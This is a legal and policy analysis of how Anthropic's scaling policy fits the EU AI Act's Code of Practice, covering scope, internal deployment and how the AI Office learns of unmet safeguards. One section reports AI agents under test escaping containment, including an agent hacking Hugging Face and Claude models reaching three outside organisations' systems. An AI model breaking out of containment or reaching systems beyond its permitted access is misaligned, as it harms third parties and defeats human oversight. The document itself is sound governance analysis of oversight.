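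Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He described the six-week training delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models to research future ones. The article, a CNN report, mentions no RSP clause that required any of this. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will accept what Amodei called "costly delays", but if the pause was voluntary, Anthropic can also decide when to end it.

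### Which document does the AI Office receive?

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly which document serves as its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. It is most likely the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a California AI safety law. Anthropic said at the time that the law requires developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

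Anthropic describes the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) on its Transparency Hub as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as its voluntary safety policy. The FCF covers the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine, and divides capabilities into tiers. Anthropic says in the RSP that it will use "separate documents" where regulation differs from the policy or requires more.

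None of this proves that the AI Office receives the FCF. Signatories need to publish only a summary, so Anthropic could have given the EU a longer, unpublished version or a separate document. Anthropic also published the FCF four months after the Act's duties began to apply. For any model it notified the AI Office about in those months, it must have used another document or relied on the leeway the Office gave signatories in the first year.

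The choice of document matters because the criteria in the EU framework determine whether Anthropic may proceed with a model under the Code. The RSP's weaker promises would not excuse a breach of those criteria. Anthropic also could not keep one document for the EU and make its decisions under another. According to the commitments reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the framework's purpose is to outline the processes and measures that signatories "implement". If Anthropic decided on releases by the RSP's rules, a framework that omitted those rules would be inaccurate.

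### The two texts compared

The table compares version 3.4 of the RSP with the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust in the table is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

| | RSP, version 3.4 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risk the provider finds |
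| **Who sets the thresholds** | Anthropic | The provider, which must justify them to the AI Office |
| **A missing safeguard** | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors | The provider may not proceed until it finds the risks acceptable |
| **Outside evaluation** | Outsiders review Anthropic's reasoning, but Anthropic must arrange this only in certain cases | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exemptions |
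| **Reporting to a regulator** | None, but Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | The AI Office receives the framework and a Model Report |
| **Internal responsibility** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and inform the board and the Trust | The provider assigns four kinds of responsibility and the resources to carry them out |
| **Amendment** | The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes them | The provider makes changes, records its reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office |

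The RSP has no threshold for cyber offence or harmful manipulation, so a model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking would not cross any RSP threshold. Anthropic does study cyber risks outside the RSP and restricts some cyber uses of its models, but the Code also requires it to define tiers for cyber risk and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

The Code may also be stricter about insiders. It requires a signatory's security goal to cover insider threats. In May 2025, two months before signing the Code, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security must withstand. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. Anthropic could reconcile this exclusion with the Code by protecting only against ordinary insiders, but it would have to explain why that was enough for a more capable model.

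#### Outside evaluation

Under the RSP, outside reviewers examine Anthropic's reasoning in a Risk Report and publish any disagreements, whereas the Code's evaluators only test the model. Anthropic must arrange such a review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request one.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how useful this can be. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. Critics say the Code lacks this kind of check on a company's own criteria. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose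 whether Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted information.

#### Internal responsibility

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must define and allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must describe this allocation in its framework. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which they take a "reasoned and balanced approach to risk".

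The study focuses on how to allocate the four responsibilities, because it finds that this most needs clarification. It interprets the text using the usual methods of EU law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers providers a checklist.

Anthropic already has much of this structure. Its Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, approves decisions about models and receives reports of possible breaches. The board and the Trust have a supervisory role, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. But the Officer also proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it, so one person holds several responsibilities that the Code's separate categories of ownership and assurance seem designed to divide. Anthropic might answer that the annual outside review provides the assurance, but that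 review covers only procedure, not whether the decisions were sound.

#### Amendment

Neither the RSP nor the Code gives an outsider a veto over changes Anthropic makes. A weaker RSP becomes the policy once Anthropic's board approves it, but if Anthropic weakens its EU framework, the new version must still meet the Code's standards, and the AI Office can challenge it if it does not.

### Can a competitor's conduct make a risk acceptable?

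Suppose a rival already sells a poorly protected model that can help experts develop biological weapons. Anthropic has an equally capable model, but one of the safeguards its EU framework requires is not ready. May Anthropic release its model because an attacker could use the rival's instead?

Under what the RSP calls "marginal risk analysis", Anthropic may take into account that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose. If it relies on this argument while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

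Anthropic's best case under the Code would rest on how the provider measures risk. Measure 4.1 lets the provider set the acceptance criteria, and Commitment 4 concerns the risks "stemming from the model". If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, Anthropic could argue that very little additional risk stems from its own model. The Code's description of the risks gives this argument some support. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which draws on the Code, describes the biological risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and a model cannot lower those barriers very much if another model has already removed them.

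Anthropic could also point to Commitment 6, which exempts models less capable than one anyone can download. The drafters therefore accepted that other models can make a safeguard pointless. Finally, Article 55 of the Act concerns EU-level systemic risk, and one more model might barely change the total risk.

The case against starts from the same words, because the test in Commitment 4 is whether the risks from this model are acceptable, not whether they are smaller than the risks from another. A second dangerous model gives attackers an alternative if the first company repairs its safeguards, blocks their accounts or withdraws its product. If each company could justify its model by pointing to the other's, neither would ever have to stop, and the duty to reduce risk would have little effect when the danger was greatest.

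The exemption in Commitment 6 also helps Anthropic less than it first appears to, because it applies only to security and does not cover rival models that are merely on sale. A lawyer for the AI Office would argue that the drafters knew how to write an exception for other companies' models and chose a narrow one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies with the Code, likewise summarises Measure 4.2 as a "go/no-go" decision based on whether the risks are acceptable, with no reference to competitors.

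The second reading is stronger, although it leaves some room for evidence about rival models. Such evidence can help a provider estimate how much its own model would actually help an attacker. The rival model would have to be already available and comparably capable, since one that a competitor might release next month does not reduce the risk today. The evidence would be of little use for assessing loss of control, where the danger comes from how Anthropic's own model behaves.

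Anthropic's main reason for changing the RSP fits the Code even less well. Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops will lose influence and the ability to do safety research. That may be true, but Measure 4.2 depends on the model's risk, and the benefits of continuing do not reduce that risk.

Using the argument would also cause a problem for Anthropic. Under the RSP, it must acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. Such an acknowledgment in a Risk Report could become evidence that the model's risks are unacceptable under the Code. Anthropic could reply that a "significant" risk may still be acceptable, but it would have to show this using the criteria in its EU framework.

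### What the rewrite of 2026 shows

Whether Anthropic had to notify the AI Office of the February rewrite depends on which document was its EU framework. If the framework was the RSP, the Code's rules on recording changes and sending them to the AI Office applied. If it was the FCF or an unpublished document, changing the RSP alone did not trigger those rules. Anthropic would then have had to update the framework only if the rewrite also changed how the company assessed or accepted risks in practice.

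In neither case did Anthropic need permission, and because the Commission's enforcement powers were still months away, it could have objected only informally.

The timing suggests that Anthropic knew the old pledge might soon be hard to keep. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for AI research, but reported that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of misaligned models. The timing does not prove that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid that requirement, and it published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks anyway.

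In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but argues that the company broke promises that others had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. The criticism is fair even if Anthropic's reasoning about competition is correct, because a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company that made it.

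Signing the Code did not prevent Anthropic from loosening its own policy. Anthropic had separated the RSP from the FCF two months earlier, which may even have made this easier, since it could rewrite its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the document it uses for regulators. But the separation also limits what the rewrite achieved, because Anthropic's board could remove the old pledge from the RSP but not Measure 4.2 from the Code or the duty to mitigate systemic risk from the Act.

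## Do the duties cover training and internal use, or only release in Europe?

The duties clearly apply to a model that Anthropic releases in the EU, and the company must then also account for risks that arose during training. Before release, the AI Office has much weaker grounds for intervening. Lawyers disagree about whether the duties cover models that a company uses only internally. The Act probably does not cover a model sold only outside the EU.

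These limits matter because Anthropic makes much of a scaling decision before release. By the time a European customer sees a model, Anthropic has already decided whether to train it, how long to train it and whether its own staff may use it.

### The conflicting texts

Article 2 sets the scope of the Act. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a chapter of a legal commentary, reviews the provisions for and against covering internal use. For general-purpose models, the Act applies to providers that place them on the EU market. For AI systems, meaning models combined with the software and interfaces that let them act, it also applies to providers that put them into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".

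Several provisions suggest that the duties start at release:

- **Article 2(8)** excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.
- **Article 3(63)** defines general-purpose models, and leaves out those that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.
- **Recital 97** provides that the duties should apply "once" a model is on the market. It also exempts a provider's own model in "purely internal processes", if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

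Other texts suggest an earlier start:

- **Article 52** requires a provider to notify the Commission of a model that will meet the compute threshold, normally before release.
- **Article 55(1)** includes risks that stem from a model's development.
- **Recitals 114 and 115** call for risk assessment and cybersecurity along the entire model lifecycle, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.
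- **The Commission's guidelines** take the lifecycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run", in the wording that PPC Land quotes.
- **The Code** applies the lifecycle duty to development before release, and Measure 4.2 covers a model's development and use.

Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The guidelines and the Code rank lower still. But each reading has articles that support it, so this ranking does not settle whether the duties cover training and internal use or only release in Europe.

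The texts are fairly consistent if the early duties depend on a later release. On this reading, a provider that brings a model to the EU market must show that it managed the risks before release, including those in training. It would not have to show this for a model it never brings to market. Pistillo similarly separates the duties that apply before the release of a model the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company.

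The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Tech Policy Press that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market.

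### Training a more capable model

If Anthropic started a large training run before it had the security controls that its EU framework requires for the resulting model, Article 2(8) would seem to exempt the training itself. A commercial aim would make no difference, because recital 25 extends the exemption to "product-oriented" research, testing and development.

It is less certain how much of the development work the exclusion covers. Pistillo divides a typical development cycle into planning and experiments, pre-training, and post-training, in which the developer refines the model. He thinks the exclusion could cover all of these stages or only some. But the wording of Article 2(8) doesn't obviously separate them, and a court would need a reason to apply the exclusion to small experiments but not to the main training run.

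The Commission's best argument is probably that Article 52 requires a provider to report a model that may still be in training, so the drafters cannot have meant to ignore models until release. But Article 52 requires only notice and doesn't oblige the provider to stop work on the model. Early notice also makes sense on the narrower reading, since it gives the AI Office time to prepare for a model that will soon be on the market.

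The Office's strongest powers also fit that reading. Soares describes powers to have a provider restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, which make sense only if the model is on the market or about to be. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told her that the legal powers are sufficient, but he too spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

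Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap. It argues that the definitions of a model, a provider and placing on the market together mean that the duties apply only once a model is released, because the drafters had finished models in mind. The commentary describes the definitions fairly but gives little weight to Article 52 and to Article 55's reference to development.

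By signing the Code, Anthropic accepted Measure 4.2, which bars it from continuing development while the risks are unacceptable. But the Code is a means of proving compliance with Article 55. If Article 55 does not yet apply to a model in training, Anthropic has no compliance to prove at that stage. A breach of Measure 4.2 during training would then matter mainly at release, when the company would have to explain how it had handled the risks.

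One important exception follows from the Commission's rule that all versions from one large pre-training run are the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider never creates a new model. So if an earlier version of Claude is already on sale in the EU, a more capable version from the same run counts as a model already on the market. Article 2(8) covers only work "prior to" a model's placement on the market, so on this view it would no longer protect the newer version's training.

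Anthropic could object that the guidelines do not bind it and that a much more capable version is a new model in the ordinary sense. That objection would be awkward if Anthropic had relied on the same rule to claim a longer deadline for older models. In any case, the rule does not help the AI Office with a flagship model from a new pre-training run, and such runs are likely to produce the largest jumps in capability.

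### Using the model only inside the company

Internal deployment means that a developer makes a model available to its own staff without releasing it, either as a stage before release or permanently. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo, and Anthropic has reported substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before its release. Pistillo also cites a May 2026 METR report that found companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

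Internal use can be risky even if no customer gets access. A model may help design and train its successor with little human oversight, or it may get into systems its developer meant to keep it out of. Anthropic uses Claude models to help develop later ones, so a rule that exempted internal use would exempt a central part of its scaling.

The Act does not expressly mention internal deployment. Pistillo's most persuasive argument for including it has four steps:

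1. A model needs tools, permissions and an interface to do useful work, so a company normally builds it into an AI system before giving it to staff. The European Commission takes a similar view of AI agents, which it says typically contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems.
2. A company that supplies such a system for its own use in the EU puts it into service.
3. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market.
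4. The duties for models then apply, even though nobody outside the company can use the model.

The third step is the weakest. The scope rule in Article 2(1)(a) covers putting systems into service but does not mention putting models into service, so the argument relies on a recital to widen the meaning of "placing on the market". A court might accept this as interpretation or reject it as an extension of the law.

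Recital 97 also contains the exemption for purely internal processes. Anthropic could rely on it for a model that only its researchers used, but the AI Office could object on two grounds. First, the recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which appears to exclude the most capable models from the exemption. Second, if staff use a model to write the code for Claude products or to train the next Claude, that process may well be essential to a product for others, in which case the exemption would not apply.

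Pistillo also argues that "placing on the market" can include supplying a model for the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines give this some support, because their examples of models placed on the market include one "used for internal processes". But Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and notes that it would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

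Article 2(6) offers companies a different defence by exempting models and systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". Pistillo reads this narrowly because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To help distinguish the two kinds of research, he looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop or scale up a product.

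By analogy, scientific research would include training a small model to deceive so that researchers can study deception, but not improving the training methods or chip efficiency of commercial models. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits, since some purely scientific projects are enormous. Still, a general-purpose Claude model that staff use for coding, product work and research would be hard to fit within the "sole purpose" test on any reading.

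The argument for including internal use is weaker when that use happens outside the EU. If Anthropic gives an unreleased system to staff in a European office, it is using the system in the EU. If only researchers in San Francisco have access, the AI Office would need another connection to the EU. Pistillo suggests Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it, for example when American researchers share a system's results with European colleagues. But that provision concerns systems, so it does not by itself make the duties for models apply.

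Pistillo concludes that internal deployment could trigger the Act, subject to the exception for science. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that published a summary of the analysis, calls the issue "an open question". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that AI used only in-house falls outside the Act. The case for coverage is strongest when European staff use a finished model for product work, and weakest when researchers outside Europe test a model that is still in training.

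There is also a policy argument for covering internal use. If the Act covered ordinary AI systems used internally but not those built on the most capable models, it would leave the larger danger unregulated. That would be odd, though legislators do sometimes leave such gaps. California's legislature avoided this one in SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, so Anthropic has to address those risks in California even if the EU's duties turn out not to reach them.

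### Selling the model elsewhere and withholding it in Europe

The Act is clearest about a model that a company releases in the United States but not in the EU. It defines placing on the market as first making a model available "on the Union market", so a model that nobody can obtain or use in the EU does not meet the definition.

The Commission has suggested that the duties extend beyond services offered in Europe. In April 2026, when Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the company had committed to the Code and that "in this framework" it must assess and mitigate risks from "a service that may or may not be offered in Europe", according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

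The reference to the Code makes Regnier's claim narrower than saying that the Act covers every powerful model in the world. His words fit a model whose provider has not yet decided whether to release it in Europe, since the provider would need to have assessed the risks if it later chose to do so. They also fit Measure 4.2, which covers use by "other actors" and does not expressly limit this to users in Europe.

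His claim is harder to defend for a model that will never be offered in the EU, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to foreign sales. An attacker could use a model bought in America against a European hospital. That is a good reason for the EU to want a wider law, but it does not change what "the Union market" means.

To withhold a model from the EU, a company must also actually keep it off the EU market. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and that the EU lacked access. Limiting the number of customers does not avoid the Act, because supplying even a few companies for business use in the EU could count as placing the model on the market, with or without payment. An American customer might also build the model into a product that it sells in Europe. Anthropic would need contracts and technical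 controls to prevent this in order to argue that the model was not on the EU market.

Under its same-model rule, the Commission could also say that the duties already applied to the withheld version if it came from the same pre-training run as one already on sale in Europe. If the model came from a new run, however, withholding it from Europe seems to be a lawful way to avoid Article 55, though the provider would lose European sales. The Code also lists withholding as one of the steps for a model whose risks are unacceptable, although its drafters presumably did not expect the provider to sell the same model elsewhere.

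### The October 2026 dispute over escaped test agents

In summer 2026, AI agents being tested escaped the environments meant to contain them. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

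After the AI Office sent the companies formal requests for information, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that legal experts doubted the Office's power to investigate. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, he also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

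An anonymous Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the text better. Article 2(8) names testing explicitly, and the definition of making a model available refers to its "supply", which suggests that the provider gives it to someone on purpose. A company whose agent breaks into another company's servers has not supplied that company with a model. A model's "impact on the EU market" matters in deciding whether a risk is systemic, but the Act applies only if the model is made available.

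Gori mentions a related problem in EU product liability law, where manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether an AI company should only have to say that it didn't want an escape, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one. The second approach seems more sensible when the developer knows that its system may try to escape. But this question is about whether the company was at fault, and the AI Office would first have to show that the Act applied.

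If the Act begins to apply only when a model escapes, as the official's position implies, OpenAI had no duty under it to contain the model beforehand. The Commission could then demand reports and corrective measures after an escape, but would struggle to punish the weak containment that caused it. If the duties instead applied throughout training, as the Commission told Tech Policy Press in September, it could reverse its decision not to enforce them during testing.

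The Commission's actions suggest the second view. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about a test incident in May, in which models escaped and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first information requests asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). That question concerns conditions before any escape, although asking it does not prove that the Office can penalise a company for its answer.

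The Commission may have better arguments than the comparison with a virus. Scannell's general statement does not cover a model that was already on the EU market when the company tested it, or one that the company was also using for other work. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI was already using that model for ordinary work, and some of that work took place in the EU, the Commission could argue that internal deployment had brought the model under the Act before it escaped. The Commission would need evidence of where and how OpenAI used the model.

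The official's theory is harder to apply to Anthropic. The Hugging Face case affected customers in the EU, but the reports identify no comparable European effect from the access to the three organisations. Anthropic could accept the theory and still deny that it covers its own incident. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico notes that the Commission's broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies.

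Even if the Commission won such a case, the official's theory would give the AI Office little control over an ordinary training run. Anthropic could train a new model without a required safeguard, and as long as nothing escaped, the Office would have no occasion to enforce the Act until Anthropic prepared to release the model in Europe.

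## What would the AI Office learn about an unmet safeguard, and when?

The AI Office would probably learn about an unmet safeguard on the day Anthropic released the model, or up to three weeks later. Before then, it should know that the model is coming and roughly which safeguards Anthropic's framework requires. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a deadline for telling the Office that one of those safeguards isn't ready. The Office would find out earlier only if Anthropic volunteered the information, an employee reported it, or the Office asked and got an answer.

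The table lists the main channels. The deadlines for the framework, Model Report and incident reports come from the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Before or after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice of a new model (Article 52)** | The model meets the compute threshold, or the provider learns that it will | Two weeks | Normally before |
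| **Framework** | The Article 52 notice, and later any update | Five business days after the provider confirms the framework or update | Before, with updates at any time |
| **Model Report** | Release | The day of release, or up to 15 business days later | At release or after |
| **Serious incident report** | The provider learns that its model was involved | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Usually after |
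| **Outside evaluators** | Their tests of the model | They report through the Model Report, or publish later | At release or after |
| **Scientific Panel alert (Article 90)** | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level | None | Either |
| **Whistleblower Tool** | Someone working with the provider reports a possible violation | None | Either |
| **Complaint Tool and downstream channel** | Someone alleges an infringement | None | Normally after |
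| **Request for information (Article 91)** | The Commission decides to ask | The date in the request | Either |

### Early information about a new model

The Office learns from the Article 52 notice that a provider is developing a model with systemic risk and how much computing power the training run will use, but nothing about safeguards.

The framework is more useful because it covers both "implemented and planned" measures, so the Office might see that a protection was only planned. But it describes a company's general approach, not the state of one model. A company that already has a framework presumably doesn't have to write a new one for each model, so the Office might receive nothing new before the next Claude release.

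An unmet safeguard should appear in the provider's periodic review of its framework, which must cover any failure to follow the framework and the reasons. But the Code only requires the provider to send the Office the framework and its updates, not the review. If Anthropic recorded a missed safeguard in the review without changing the framework, the Office might have to ask to see the review.

The Office can also get some warning from the Model Report on an earlier model. The report must describe in general terms how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans for them. It must also cover the model's use in developing other models. If Anthropic described a planned safeguard in one report and the next model came without it, the Office would have an obvious reason to ask why.

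### The Model Report

Under Commitment 7, the provider must prepare a Model Report before release but only has to give the Office access to it "by the time" the model goes on the market. The Code has no waiting period during which the Office could read the report and object.

An accurate report would make an unmet safeguard hard to miss. Among other things, the provider must include:

- its justification for calling the risks acceptable;
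- the safety mitigations in place and their limitations;
- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards working and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The provider may redact only what national security laws require it to redact. For Anthropic, those laws would include American ones, so the exception could matter for tests related to weapons.

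A provider that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risks. The interim report need not contain the full test results or the list of safeguards, so the Office may see the provider's conclusion up to three weeks before the evidence.

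Suppose a provider with no existing framework learns on 4 January 2027 that its next model will cross the compute threshold, and it uses all the time the rules allow:

1. **18 January:** It notifies the Commission.
2. **15 February:** It confirms its framework, and the Office has a copy by 22 February.
3. **10 May:** Testers get round the model's cyber filter. The provider owes the Office no report of this.
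4. **1 June:** It releases the model, having decided that other safeguards make up for the filter, and sends an interim report.
5. **22 June:** It sends the full report, including the test results.

The Office would first read the provider's reasoning three weeks after the filter failed, and might wait six weeks for the results. If the provider had instead weakened its framework in May, it would have had to send the Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The Office could therefore be alerted sooner if the provider rewrote its framework than if it kept the framework and argued that the safeguard was unnecessary.

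The Model Report is also tied to release. If Anthropic followed the Code and held a model back because a safeguard was missing, it would not have to submit a report on that model. The same would apply if Anthropic kept the model for its own staff, although its reports on other models might mention it.

Once a model is on the market, the provider must update its report if something materially undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. It has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report, then five business days to give the Office access to it. If the provider deliberately changes the model, for instance by adding tools, and the change undermines those reasons, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

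### Serious incidents

Commitment 9 turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, save in exceptional circumstances:

- **Two days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack or the theft or escape of the model itself.
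- **Ten days** for a death.
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

Reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. An analysis of the cause, including any safeguard that failed, can come later. The provider must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Office could therefore hear of a break-in within five days but wait weeks to learn which safeguard had failed.

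The Commission also published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template's fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires.

A missing safeguard is not in itself an incident, and a near miss (a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not) has no reporting deadline of its own. A near miss may require the provider to review its framework or update its Model Report, but the Office would learn of it more slowly that way.

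The threshold for a serious incident is also disputed. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Whether the Act covers models in testing is disputed too. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the law needed updating for this reason.

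### Evaluators, experts and whistleblowers

Outside evaluators may know about a weak safeguard before release, but the Code does not call for them to alert the Office. The provider includes their reports, if available, in the Model Report, subject to confidentiality agreements. Evaluators can also tell the Office directly what access and resources they received, but only when the provider submits the Model Report.

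Evaluators have more freedom after release. The provider must give an adequate number of them free access to its most capable released model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. An evaluator could therefore reveal a problem that the provider had played down, though customers would already have the model.

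The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the Office and national authorities. The panel had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can then investigate. The panel has no right to inspect an unreleased model, although it can ask the Commission to request information. Its alerts are therefore more likely to follow public evidence than to uncover a gap that only Anthropic knows about.

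An employee could tell the AI Office about an unmet safeguard. When enforcement began, the Office launched a Whistleblower Tool for people working with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models, and promised to keep their reports confidential. The tool is the only way the Office could learn of an unmet safeguard in an unreleased model without Anthropic's cooperation. Its value depends on whether staff trust it. EU law protects whistleblowers, but an employee in San Francisco may doubt how much that protection would help against an American employer. The Code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as one sign of a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than banning retaliation.

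The other two tools are less likely to give early warning. The Complaint Tool covers AI systems that the Office supervises, which would include a provider's products built on its own models. Companies that build on another firm's model can report that firm through a separate channel. Users and business customers can describe how a released model behaves, but they will seldom know whether it has met the company's internal criteria.

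### Compliance dialogues and the July incidents

During the first year, the Office relied on information from providers and "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice", and the Commission expected to intensify them after August 2026.

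Anthropic could use these dialogues to disclose a delayed safeguard months before release. But the Commission has not published what companies told it, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company gave such a warning.

The incidents of July 2026 were the first public test of what companies tell Brussels. On 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the attack on Hugging Face, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its Claude models. According to Reuters, officials said both companies had informed the Commission before going public. One official added that the companies would provide more information and the Commission might follow up "more formally".

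Anthropic's early notice counts in its favour, but the failure had already happened. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the company apparently began looking after OpenAI's disclosure. It found the three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated models connected to the internet. Anthropic could not have told the Office about the missing safeguard before that review because it did not yet know about the problem.

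### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that is the number of companies that received questions about copyright, and only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety.

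Those safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she told Euractiv that the Office had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that shares more in those talks may therefore face fewer formal questions.

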